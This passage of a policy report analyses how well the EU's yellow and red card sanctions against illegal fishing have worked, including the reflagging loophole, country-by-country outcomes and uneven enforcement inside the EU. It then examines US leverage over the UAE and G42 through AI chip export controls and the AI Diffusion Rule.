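Belize is the only one of the four with direct evidence that a leader chose exports over another source of income. Guinea's record fits a similar choice, but its government may have cared more about the fish stolen from its waters. Four countries are too few to separate the effects of the size of the loss, the cost of reform and the ability to carry it out.

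### How a vessel escapes the ban

The ban follows the flag, so an owner can avoid it by changing flags. This takes four steps:

1. The owner removes the vessel from the banned country's register.
2. The owner registers it in another country whose catch certificates the EU accepts.
3. The vessel goes on fishing, perhaps in the same waters with the same crew, and the new flag state validates a catch certificate for its fish.
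4. An importer presents the certificate in an EU state. Officials find that it is genuine and that the EU has not banned the country that issued it, so they let the fish in.

All of this is legal, unlike smuggling restricted AI chips through a third country. The auditors point out that international law gives the EU no basis to stop a vessel from changing flags, and conclude that this limits the economic effect of red cards.

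Changing flags is most useful to owners whose vessels have not been caught fishing illegally. EU states must also check that a vessel is not on a blacklist for illegal fishing, and a blacklisted vessel stays on the list under its new flag. The Amorinn, for example, was among the eight blacklisted Belizean vessels in November 2013. Twelve years later it was still on the Mediterranean fisheries commission's blacklist, which shows three earlier names, two earlier flags (Togo and Belize) and an unknown current flag (GFCM, 2025).

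Reflagging can also do some good. If a vessel moves to a country that tracks it and punishes offences, the EU has achieved much of what it wanted, even if the banned country never reforms. But the vessel may move to another lax register instead. Cameroon, for example, registered another blacklisted vessel after its yellow card in 2021, according to a Commission statement published by EUbusiness. The EU can then warn the new flag state, but the yellow card stage alone takes at least six months, and the owner can move the vessel again in that time.

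The loophole is clear from the rules, but we don't know how much fish passes through it. No one seems to have traced where the vessels that left Belize went, or whether their fish reached the EU.

### Foreign vessels in a banned country's waters

A ban also doesn't cover foreign vessels that fish in the banned country's waters. Listing a country keeps EU vessels out of its waters, but a Chinese-flagged trawler could have fished off Guinea in 2015 and sold its catch in Europe with a Chinese certificate.

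This gap matters most when the country's main failing is poor policing of its own waters. Many of the offenders off Guinea were foreign, so a ban on fish from Guinean vessels did not affect their trade. Pressure on Guinea's government had to come from its own exporters and the loss of European partners. The ban also kept European fishing companies out of Guinea's waters while their competitors retained access.

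The EU could close this gap only by banning fish based on where it was caught as well as who caught it. That would penalise vessels that had bought valid licences and obeyed the rules. It would also draw the EU into disputes with their flag states, some of which have good control systems.

### What later rules changed

The auditors found the cards useful overall and said they had triggered reform in most of the countries concerned. They described both gaps in 2022 but did not recommend closing either. Their recommendations covered digital certificates, import checks and penalties inside the EU.

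In a reply to the European Parliament, Costas Kadis, the current fisheries commissioner, presented the CATCH database, now compulsory in the EU, as part of stronger import controls (Kadis (2026), in *Answer given by Mr Kadis on behalf of the European Commission*). But CATCH does not close the reflagging gap, because a reflagged vessel has a genuine certificate and uses it only once. Kadis also mentions that in 2017 the North Pacific Fisheries Commission found seven cases of two vessels sharing the same name and number, and officials who cannot tell two vessels apart will also struggle to follow one that changes flags.

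The 2023 amendment to the IUU Regulation requires EU owners to take their vessels off a listed country's register, which is in effect the first step of reflagging. If the owners then join another lax register that the EU has not banned, they can keep selling fish to Europe.

The EU may not know which owners the rule applies to. Oceana found that EU citizens and companies have no clear obligation to tell EU authorities about fishing vessels they own under foreign flags. It identified at least 105 vessels, presumed to be EU-owned, under the flags of 20 countries that the EU considers risky on grounds such as fishing or tax (Oceana, *NGOs urge the European Commission to end the use of 'flags of convenience' in fisheries*, 2026). When the Commission issued its first eight warnings in 2012, the Greens in the European Parliament were already complaining that EU companies had vessels registered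 in or operating from some of the warned countries (Greens/EFA, *illegal fisheries*).

In June 2025 the Commission promised in its European Ocean Pact to tackle flags of convenience and make vessel ownership fully transparent. A public record of owners would let officials track an owner from one flag to the next, but the EU would still need a rule that lets them refuse the fish.

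## What the record of all warned countries shows

By July 2022 the Commission had warned 27 countries, according to the European Court of Auditors. It had lifted 14 of the yellow cards after one to four years. Another six countries had received red cards, and three of those had since left the Council's list. The remaining seven were still under their first warning. The Commission had cleared 17 of the 27 countries (63%) at some point. Two of the 17, Ghana and Panama, had already received a second yellow card, so 15 (56%) had been cleared and not warned again.

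The results since then are poorer. In 2023 the Commission gave red cards to Cameroon and to Trinidad and Tobago, two of the seven waiting countries. The legal database Lexaris records one more warning, given to Senegal on 27 May 2024, which brought the total to 28. The Commission's *Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2024) reports that the Commission had lifted only one yellow card since the end of 2020. It was probably that of Kiribati, a Pacific island state that waited four and a half years, according to the Commission's *EU lifts Kiribati's “yellow card” following reforms of its fisheries control system* (2020). If so, the Commission lifted no yellow cards from 2021 to 2023, after lifting 14 in just over six years.

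The countries that found reform easiest had probably left the list of warned countries already, and the pandemic limited the Commission's visits for part of this period. The Commission may also have become more careful. When it warned Panama again, the fisheries commissioner said he wanted results to last, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies the Republic of Panama* (2019). The Commission says its main difficulty abroad is getting enough political support for reform in the countries concerned.

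The table covers 20 of the 28 countries.

| Country | First yellow card | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji, Togo, Vanuatu | November 2012 | Cleared in October 2014 |
| South Korea | November 2013 | Cleared in April 2015 |
| Philippines | June 2014 | Cleared in April 2015 |
| Thailand | April 2015 | Cleared in January 2019 |
| Taiwan | 2015 | Cleared after three and a half years |
| Kiribati | 2016 | Cleared in December 2020 |
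| Panama | November 2012 | Cleared in October 2014, warned again in December 2019, still under warning in November 2026 |
| Ghana | November 2013 | Cleared in October 2015, warned again in June 2021, still under warning about five years later |
| Vietnam | October 2017 | Still under warning in early December 2026 |
| Ecuador | 2019 | Still under warning in January 2026 |
| Belize | November 2012 | Red card in November 2013, off the list in December 2014 |
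| Guinea | November 2012 | Red card in November 2013, off the list in October 2016 |
| Sri Lanka | November 2012 | Red card, off the list after 20 months |
| Cambodia | November 2012 | Red card in November 2013, still listed |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 2014 | Red card in 2017, still listed |
| Comoros | 2015 | Red card in 2017, still listed |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2016 | Red card in September 2023, still listed |
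| Cameroon | February 2021 | Red card in January 2023, still listed |

A country can spend years under warning and still end up with a ban. Belize, Guinea and Cambodia went from yellow card to red in one year, but Trinidad and Tobago took seven, according to Agence Europe's *Trinidad and Tobago receives a red card for its lax approach*. Vietnam is now in its tenth year under warning, and Trinidad and Tobago's late ban gives it less reason to feel safe than its own years without a ban suggest.

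### The chance of a ban

In the auditors' count, 6 of the 27 warned countries were later banned. This gives a first estimate of 22% for p in the condition for reform, the chance that a warning becomes a ban if the government does not reform. Two more of the 27 received red cards in 2023, which raises the estimate to 8 in 27, or 30%.

Both figures are too low, because they include governments that reformed and so were no longer at risk. Leaving out the 14 countries that cleared their yellow cards gives 8 bans among 13 countries, or 62%. That estimate depends on which countries count as having reformed. If Ghana's and Panama's first reforms were too shallow to count, it falls to 8 in 15, or 53%. The Commission could still ban some of the countries waiting for a decision.

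A large exporter would be wrong to apply this average to itself. Thailand, Ecuador and Vietnam, the three countries that the auditors name as important trading partners, have spent a combined total of about 19 years under warning (counting Ecuador up to January 2026), and none has received a red card. If each country's risk were 5% a year, the chance of no red card in 19 years would be 0.95 to the power of 19, or 38%. At 15% a year, it would be about 5%. The record is therefore consistent with a small annual risk but would be unlikely if the risk were large. This calculation assumes the same risk every year, although Thailand was reforming for most of its time under warning.

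Exporting to the EU does not fully protect a country from a red card. Sri Lanka received one even though it sold fresh tuna to Europe. It left the list of red-carded countries after 20 months, compared with 13 for Belize and 35 for Guinea, according to Popescu and Chahri's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing* (2017).

### Trade with the EU and the speed of reform

If the threat worked mainly through lost sales, countries that sell a lot of fish to the EU should clear their cards faster. Fourteen of the 27 warned countries had little or no fish trade with the EU. There are figures or other evidence on how much was at stake for seven countries, but the figures measure different things in different years.

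| Country | Fish trade with the EU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 52% of fishery exports in 2025 | Under warning for more than six years |
| Panama | 8% of fish output in 2025 | Warned twice |
| Thailand | About 6% of fishery exports in 2019–2020 | Cleared in under four years |
| Vietnam | A ban would have cost about 6% of seafood exports in 2017 | Under warning for more than nine years |
| Guinea | Small after the EU suspended imports in 2007 over health rules | Left the list after 35 months |
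| Cambodia | None | Listed since 2014 |
| Cameroon | None | Listed since 2023 |

The countries that sold no fish to the EU did not reform in time to avoid a ban, as the condition predicts. Cameroon could not have sold fish there even without a ban, because it had not met EU health standards, according to EUbusiness's *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing in general and in Cameroon* (2023). Among the other countries, trade is a poor guide to whether they reformed. Guinea reformed although it had little to lose in fish sales, which supports the view that it did so to protect its own waters.

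Ecuador is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Its fishery exports reached a record $2.45 billion in 2025, according to the head of its fisheries chamber, quoted in Expreso's *El atún se consolida y busca cerrar un capítulo pendiente*. The EU's 52% share would be worth almost $1.3 billion, well over twice what the World Bank thought a ban would cost Vietnam. Ecuador therefore has a strong reason to satisfy the Commission, and it has done a lot to try, including passing a new fisheries law in 2020 and setting up an electronic tracing system. In Expreso's *Viceministra de Pesca asegura que Ecuador cumplió*, the deputy fisheries minister says the country has met all three of the EU's demands, on its law, its tracing of fish and its penalties. She also says the card does not stop exports but makes some buyers hesitate and keeps prices down.

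If she is right, the card has lasted because the Commission is slow to recognise reform. Otherwise, even the possible loss of half its export market has not been enough to make Ecuador finish its reforms. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct because the Commission's recommendations are confidential.

Panama's main customers are the United States and Taiwan, and the head of its fisheries authority says it wants to sell more to Europe, according to La Prensa's *Unión Europea auditará a Panamá este año*. Its European sales may be low partly because of the card, so trade measured after a warning can understate what the country originally had to lose.

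### Where the fish goes after a card

Two studies examine how cards affect trade across many countries. Mundy (2018), in *The impact of the EU IUU Regulation on seafood trade flows*, used import figures for 2005 to 2016 from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. She compared how much seafood each of the then 28 EU states imported from carded countries before and after the Regulation took effect in 2010, and before and after each card. When a change was striking, she checked whether the importing state had sent the fish on to other states. Thirteen of the carded countries could export seafood to the EU during those years.

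Imports often fell around the time of a yellow card, both before and after it. Imports from several countries, including Ghana, the Philippines and Thailand, had already fallen around 2010, when importers first needed catch certificates. Imports of squid, octopus and cuttlefish from South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand fell in every EU state, possibly because exporters sold them outside Europe instead.

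Imports of frozen tuna, swordfish and shark more often shifted to a different EU state. In at least four cases, Portugal's imports of a product rose around a yellow card while Spain's fell. For swordfish and some other products, Portugal's sales to Spain also rose, so the fish may have reached the same customers by a route with weaker checks. After Thailand's card, Germany and Spain imported less processed tuna directly from Thailand, while the Netherlands imported more and then sold more processed tuna to both countries. Italy reported sudden increases or isolated peaks in imports when eight of the 13 countries received yellow cards. In some cases it sent more fish on to its neighbours, and in others Italians may have eaten the fish.

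These patterns suggest that traders look for the easiest route into the EU, but they don't prove that the fish was illegal. Tariffs, health alerts and exchange rates also changed during those years, and Mundy did not try to explain every change in trade. Her study has no comparison group of countries without cards. She wrote it to support the work of four conservation groups that want stricter import checks, though anyone can repeat the analysis with the same public data.

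*Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing* (2022) covers more countries and a longer period, with trade data from 2004 to 2020 for 26 carded countries. It uses regressions to estimate that a card significantly reduced a country's fish trade, especially if the card was red. A drop after a red card is expected, because a red card bans imports. The result for cards in general is more informative, because a yellow card doesn't restrict trade, and it fits what Thai and Ecuadorian officials have said about nervous buyers. But the data include farmed fish, which the cards don't cover, so part of the estimated effect may have another cause. The study also leaves out demand from other large buyers such as Japan, the United States and China.

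A separate part of the analysis uses logit and probit models to estimate how different factors change the probability that a country's card is lifted. Countries with more corruption and larger catches of wild fish were less likely to be cleared. This could mean that the Commission's test works, because corrupt officials enforce rules badly and a large fleet is hard to control. The study instead emphasizes that countries stay under a card for longer when they find reform difficult, and that their small-scale fishers lose sales because of failings they did not cause.

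Neither study can show where fish goes when it leaves the European market. The auditors compared the EU's rules with those of the United States and Japan, the next two largest importers. The American programme covers 13 types of seafood, which make up nearly half of US seafood imports. It relies on importers to prove that the fish is legal and does not require a certificate from the flag state. In 2022 Japan had no national scheme in force and checked only species covered by regional organisations. An exporter who gives up on Europe can therefore sell to large markets with weaker checks. For this reason, EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, Pew and WWF recommend in their study that the EU explore extending the card scheme to other key importing countries.

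### Whether cards bring countries into treaties

The clearest test of recruitment pressure would be whether countries join fishing treaties after a card, and several did. Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia joined both the Fish Stocks Agreement and the Port State Measures Agreement. Ghana and the Philippines joined the Fish Stocks Agreement after their first cards, and Guinea joined the Port State Measures Agreement while it was on the EU's list. South Korea already belonged to the Fish Stocks Agreement when the Commission warned it.

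This list is weaker evidence that the cards worked than it appears. The Port State Measures Agreement took effect only in 2016, and countries without cards were joining it in the same years as countries with them. The United States joined in 2016 and Japan in 2017, though the EU has never warned either. A fair test would compare the share of carded countries that joined each year with the share of similar uncarded countries that did. Mundy's study and the 2022 regressions deal with trade, and the conservation groups studied only countries with cards, so none of them makes this comparison.

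Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of the threat, because carded and uncarded countries both had EU encouragement and money to join the Port State Measures Agreement. The EU promotes the agreement in all its fisheries relations, and from 2020 to 2023 it was the main donor to the FAO programme that helps countries apply it. If both groups joined at the same rate, the cards might have added nothing, but the EU's promotion and funding could still have raised the rate in both.

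The timing in individual countries is more helpful. A direct effect is plausible for Thailand and Vietnam, which joined soon after receiving their cards, but much less plausible for Cambodia.

Joining a treaty also did not guarantee that a country applied it. According to Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that tracks fishing vessels, the Commission warned Panama again in 2019 partly because of how the country implemented the Port State Measures Agreement. And two carded countries, Belize and Guinea, left regional organisations.

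### Why warnings succeed more often than bans

Of the 22 countries whose first warning has led to a decision, 14 (64%) had the warning lifted and 8 received a ban. Only 3 of those 8 (38%) have since had the ban lifted. Warnings appear to work better than bans, even though a ban is the heavier penalty.

Research on economic sanctions attributes this pattern to selection. A government that fears the penalty gives in when threatened, so the country making the threat never has to impose it. The governments that face actual sanctions are mostly those that did not believe the threat or could tolerate the loss. A low success rate among them is therefore weak evidence of how well the penalty would work on an average country.

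An example with invented figures shows how this happens. A ban would cost each of three governments €100 million, staying under warning costs €5 million, and each government puts the chance of a ban at 30%. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of €35 million. A government that can reform for €20 million does so under the yellow card. If reform costs €60 million, the government waits, but reforms once the ban is certain. If it costs €150 million, the government holds out even under the ban. The ban persuades one of the two governments subjected to it. The threat of a ban also persuades the first government, which never appears among the bans.

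Belize fits the middle case, since it completed its reforms within 13 months of the red card. The EU's five remaining bans apply to countries that the warning had already failed to persuade, and at least two of the five had no fish trade with Europe to lose. A government that stops imposing bans because so few countries respond to them would also weaken its warnings.

The same selection happens before the first card, so the success rate of yellow cards leaves out countries that reformed during informal talks. Counting them would make EU pressure look more successful, but it would also credit the threat with any reforms that were due to aid. By the end of 2015, more than 55 developing countries had received technical assistance from the EU to raise fisheries standards, according to IUU Watch's *Third-country carding process* (2016). Some of them may have reformed because they received money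 and guidance.

### The Commission marks its own test

All these success rates count a country as reformed if the Commission lifted its card. The Commission also decides what each country must do, and it briefs the European Parliament's fisheries committee behind closed doors. It has an interest in showing that its policy works. Ghana's first card counts as one of the 14 successes, although the Commission later said that illegal transfers of fish had continued. The second warnings suggest that the Commission is willing to correct such judgements, but Ghana's came more than five years after its first card was lifted.

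Panama shows how hard it is to judge progress from outside. In November 2026 the government said it had met 75% of the EU's requirements, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Gobierno de Panamá cifra en 75% el cumplimiento* (2026). Earlier in the year the head of the fisheries authority had told La Prensa that its rules were 100% complete and that its whole international fleet carried observers. But in March La Estrella de Panamá had found satellite tracking on only 14% of longline vessels. The authority's figure was 34%, because it measured coverage by the fleet's capacity instead of the number of boats. The electronic tracing system, due in July, was 45% finished in August.

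In September 2026 Sebastian Kruis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission which criteria Panama still had to meet, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Eurodiputado pide a la Unión Europea retirar la tarjeta amarilla a Panamá*. He thought Panama had done enough. He also asked the Commission to consider Panama's strategic importance as the home of the canal and one of the world's largest ship registries. If the criteria were public, outsiders could see whether the Commission gives any weight to such arguments.

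The four case studies by EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, Pew and WWF rely less on the Commission's verdict. The groups interviewed people who knew the fisheries of Belize, Guinea, Solomon Islands and Thailand, and searched for evidence on laws, enforcement and how common illegal fishing was. They found improvement in all four countries. They judged the cards especially effective at changing laws, and attributed better enforcement "at least partially" to them.

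These groups campaign for the scheme, and the study recommends that the EU fund it properly. Their choice of countries matters more than their motives. They left out Cambodia, Comoros, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which were under a ban in 2022, and Ghana and Panama, which had each needed a second warning. The four countries they chose can therefore show how reform happened, but not how often cards lead to it. The groups call for more case studies and other methods.

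Nobody yet knows how much the cards have reduced illegal fishing. The estimate of worldwide illegal fishing in the European Commission's 2020 report on the Regulation is almost the same as the one for the early 2000s, but both are too rough to show a change of even several million tonnes. Before the Regulation, the Commission estimated that about 500,000 tonnes of illegal fish, worth €1.1 billion, entered the EU each year, but there is no comparable later figure.

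### Why China has no card

China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet, and the Commission has never given it a card. Popescu and Chahri's map of the first 25 warned countries shows seven in southern and eastern Asia, six in the Pacific, six in the Caribbean, five in West Africa and one in the Indian Ocean. Many are small island states. Critics can therefore complain that the EU punishes countries too weak to retaliate.

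Under the Regulation, the EU can card a country even if its vessels offend in another country's waters. Guinea fined two Chinese-owned vessels after its reform, and the Commission suspected that foreigners controlled Ghana's trawlers. The EU pressed the governments of Guinea and Ghana, which was reasonable because both had duties of their own, but it did not press the owners' home governments. A few known cases would not be enough for a card, because the Regulation requires recurrent and well-documented offences.

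The Commission has warned some countries with large fleets, including South Korea, Thailand and Taiwan. Taiwan had to rebuild the rules and controls for its distant-water fleet before the Commission cleared it, according to EUbusiness. All three are substantial fishing economies with other trade at stake, but China is much larger and could retaliate outside fishing. A ban on Chinese seafood would also hurt the European companies that buy it.

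China has never received a card, but it has a working group with the Commission that exchanges information on controls and trade at least once a year. South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand also have working groups, but the Commission had first warned and cleared all three. The United States and Japan have working groups and, like China, have never received a card. The Commission says it decides whether to open a formal dialogue based on a country's compliance with international rules and its exposure to illegal fishing. It does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether China passed this assessment or the Commission preferred to avoid a dispute.

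Which of these is true may not affect how well the threat works. If governments believe the EU will not ban a very powerful country, p is close to zero for that country whatever its fleet does. Smaller countries may also see the scheme as unfair, which makes it easier for their politicians to oppose reform.

### Uneven controls inside the EU

The Commission cannot give a card to an EU state, and several EU states fall short of what it asks of others. Between 2015 and 2019, the average fine for a similar offence across the EU ranged from about €200 in Cyprus, Lithuania and Estonia to more than €7,000 in Spain. Thai fines averaged about €2,400 after the yellow card, about 12 times the lowest EU averages, although the Thai figure mixes different kinds of offence. Romanian law capped administrative fines at €1,624. The auditors concluded that penalties in some EU states were too small to deter.

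Detection varied just as much. Italy, the United Kingdom (then still a member), Greece and Spain found over 76% of the offences that EU states reported from 2015 to 2019. World Fishing reported that Eva Lindström, who led the audit, took this as a sign of better controls in those countries rather than worse behaviour. She said that at least 16 EU states needed to improve. The Commission's checks in Denmark, Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands had found weaknesses in how catches were weighed and recorded, which led to overfishing and underreporting.

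A ban's force depends on import checks, which had similar gaps. In 2019, five EU states, including Germany and Portugal, carried out only basic checks of catch certificates. Between 2016 and 2019, Sweden, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia did not ask any country outside the EU for more information about a certificate.

The Commission also accepted the auditors' recommendation on penalties, within the limits of its role and existing law, according to the European Commission's *European Court of Auditors report* (2023). It has since opened 15 inquiries or exchanges of letters with EU states over their penalties. It can also take states to court, and it began 11 legal procedures over fisheries control between 2015 and 2021. The 2023 revision of EU law introduced minimum fines or standard rates for certain serious offences. It also required all states to use common criteria when choosing which imports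 to examine, whereas they could previously use their own.

These changes answer much of the criticism on paper, but the same is true of many of the laws that carded countries have passed. EU states turned away 93 consignments under the certificate scheme from 2020 to 2023, about 23 a year, compared with 29 in 2019, when the count still included the United Kingdom.

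## The United Arab Emirates and access to American AI chips

The United States has already made access to AI chips depend on how another country behaves. From 2023 it pressed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and its leading AI company, G42, to give up Chinese technology. By July 2026 G42 could buy the most advanced American chips without a licence. The UAE accepted these conditions in bilateral deals with Washington and did not join an AI safety treaty. The case can therefore show what one country may obtain from another by controlling chip exports, but not whether the same threat would bring the other country into a wider agreement.

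### Why the United States can refuse

A few companies, most of them American, design the leading AI chips. No rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training AI models, and buyers of AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same US approvals, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips. The US controls chips made abroad under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods produced with US technology. A chip covered by the rule stays under US control even after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

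The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on export licences. Before November 2026 it required them for advanced AI chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence wherever it is located, a requirement BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

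Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' deals for future computing power has fallen to 39%, from over 80% in 2023–2025, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Developers are turning to their own chips and to competing suppliers. Washington loses little leverage from this as long as the competing chips also need US approval.

The main alternative outside American control is Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In 2025 users complained that its Ascend chips connected poorly with each other, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. BIS was also preparing guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, so a buyer who turned to Huawei would risk an American penalty.

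### G42 breaks with Chinese suppliers

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. US officials worried that China could get American technology through the company. In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and switching to non-Chinese equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

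A few months later, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). G42 would run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The White House liked the investment because it got Huawei out of G42, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024).

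The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they developed in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said both companies would comply with US and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The reference to responsible AI is the closest the arrangement comes to an agreement on AI safety. Because the parties are two companies, the agreement created no treaty obligation for the UAE.

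### The 2025 campus and the price of a licence

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. The agreement cleared the way for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in its best-known part, Stargate UAE.

After the agreement, American companies building in the UAE still had to apply to the Commerce Department for licences, and approval could take months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Commerce officials licensed Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The licences reportedly required the buying country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

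American demands now went beyond security. Removing Huawei equipment reduces the risk that American technology reaches China, but matching investment mainly benefits the American economy. The investment also roughly doubles what a buyer must spend, which raises the cost of complying (C in the condition for reform).

### Chips without a licence until April 2027

The largest change came on 10 July 2026 with a new BIS rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS took the UAE off two lists of countries that raise concerns about missile technology and about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into a group of close partners. For advanced AI chips, however, it kept the licence requirement and exempted only certain recipients:

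- UAE government agencies may receive chips without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors do not share this exemption.
- G42 and its cloud division, Core42, may do so until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI may do so for their UAE operations, with no expiry date.
- Everyone else still needs a licence, although BIS intends to treat applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, favourably.

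The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. BIS therefore controls who may have the chips but lets buyers decide how many to order.

G42 and Core42 must reapply for their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. BIS did not define the phrase. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, reads it as requiring the companies to move their headquarters to the United States. Export-control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake.

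Reports conflict on what G42 will do. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to a US company. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi would more likely hold on to G42's status than restructure the company for it. G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

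Becoming an American company could damage G42's business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that they can use while keeping legal and political control of their data. American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that a US company holds anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the offer.

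### Demands, conduct and checks

The European Commission told Thailand which failings to correct. Washington's first demand on G42 was similarly clear, since a company can identify its Chinese suppliers and investments and get rid of them. The demand to become American is too vague for G42 to know how much independence it would have to give up. Washington may have kept it vague deliberately so that it can decide later what to ask for, perhaps including a stake in the company.

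G42 evidently took the first threat seriously, because it broke with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested and long before the campus agreement. The threat was easy to believe because US officials can block any sale that needs an export licence simply by not granting one.

The target could also act quickly, because Sheikh Tahnoon both controlled the company that wanted the chips and advised the state on security. He could weigh the gains and losses himself, whereas Thailand's government had to choose between exporters and boat owners.

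The April 2027 deadline is a weaker threat than it looks. The approval of G42 and Core42 will lapse automatically unless BIS extends it, so officials cannot postpone the deadline by doing nothing, as the Commission did with Vietnam. But the companies can apply for a new approval, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. The UAE also has leverage. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and hosts US military bases. Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, own shares in G42 and would lose if G42 could not buy chips.

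The evidence that G42 changed its conduct comes mainly from G42, Microsoft and the White House, all of which wanted the deal to look successful. Their accounts agree, and a partner that helps run the infrastructure would probably notice Huawei equipment. It is harder to detect whether a company has passed on technical knowledge or let a Chinese customer use its chips through an intermediary.

Several parties can check compliance. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop traders from diverting sensitive goods. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board and an assurance agreement with the company. But Microsoft is also an investor in G42, so reporting a breach would hurt its own interests. No international body inspects G42, and neither government has published regular compliance scores like those the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission compiled on Thailand.

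G42's break with Chinese suppliers appears to have lasted. BIS exempted the company from licensing in July 2026, nearly three years after the break, which implies that it had found no disqualifying breach. The exemption is only moderate evidence of good conduct, because Washington had other reasons to reward the UAE.

### War, investment and ambition

The strongest of these reasons was the war with Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times. BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in the war in explaining the July rule. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the announcement reflected the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran. Emirati officials had gone to the White House after the war began to ask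 for better treatment. They pointed to India, which had received trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The United States had given the UAE the same designation in September 2024.

BIS also mentioned Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion. Critics also point to a private deal made four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, when Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call the deal a major conflict of interest, but the White House denies that it is one.

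These explanations apply mainly to the access that the UAE gained in 2025 and 2026. The war and the Trump family deal cannot explain why G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers in 2023. The UAE's own ambitions explain that better. It wanted to build an AI industry to diversify its economy beyond oil, and it began campaigning for chips in the last two years of the Biden administration, at about the time G42 dropped those suppliers. This ambition made the threat effective, because a country that did not want to build AI would have lost little without American chips.

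American leverage therefore seems to have worked here, where the demand was narrow and the reward was large. G42 had to replace suppliers and sell some investments, and in return it could buy the best chips and work with Microsoft. It did not have to limit the AI systems it develops or let foreign inspectors examine them. We don't know whether the UAE would have accepted such conditions, because there is no sign that the United States asked for them.

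### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to replace such individual bargains with a general rule. BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, and exporters had to comply with most of it from 15 May. BIS wanted to give countries and companies access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

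The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained largely shut out. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the second tier, where BIS limited how much computing power exporters could send. Orders below a certain threshold did not need a licence. That threshold was more than twice the 12 million units of processing performance that BIS chose for its 2026 rule on data centres, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An order at the threshold would be more than 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

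Under the rule, a data-centre operator such as a cloud company could apply to become a validated end user. If it met security standards, it could then install chips abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. The standards would have applied from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also introduced licensing for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware.

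The second tier was the closest the United States has come to using chips for general recruitment pressure. It applied to many countries at once under published terms, and a government could double its country's limit by signing a technology security arrangement with Washington. But each arrangement would still have been bilateral. BIS never enforced the rule, so it is unknown how many governments would have signed.

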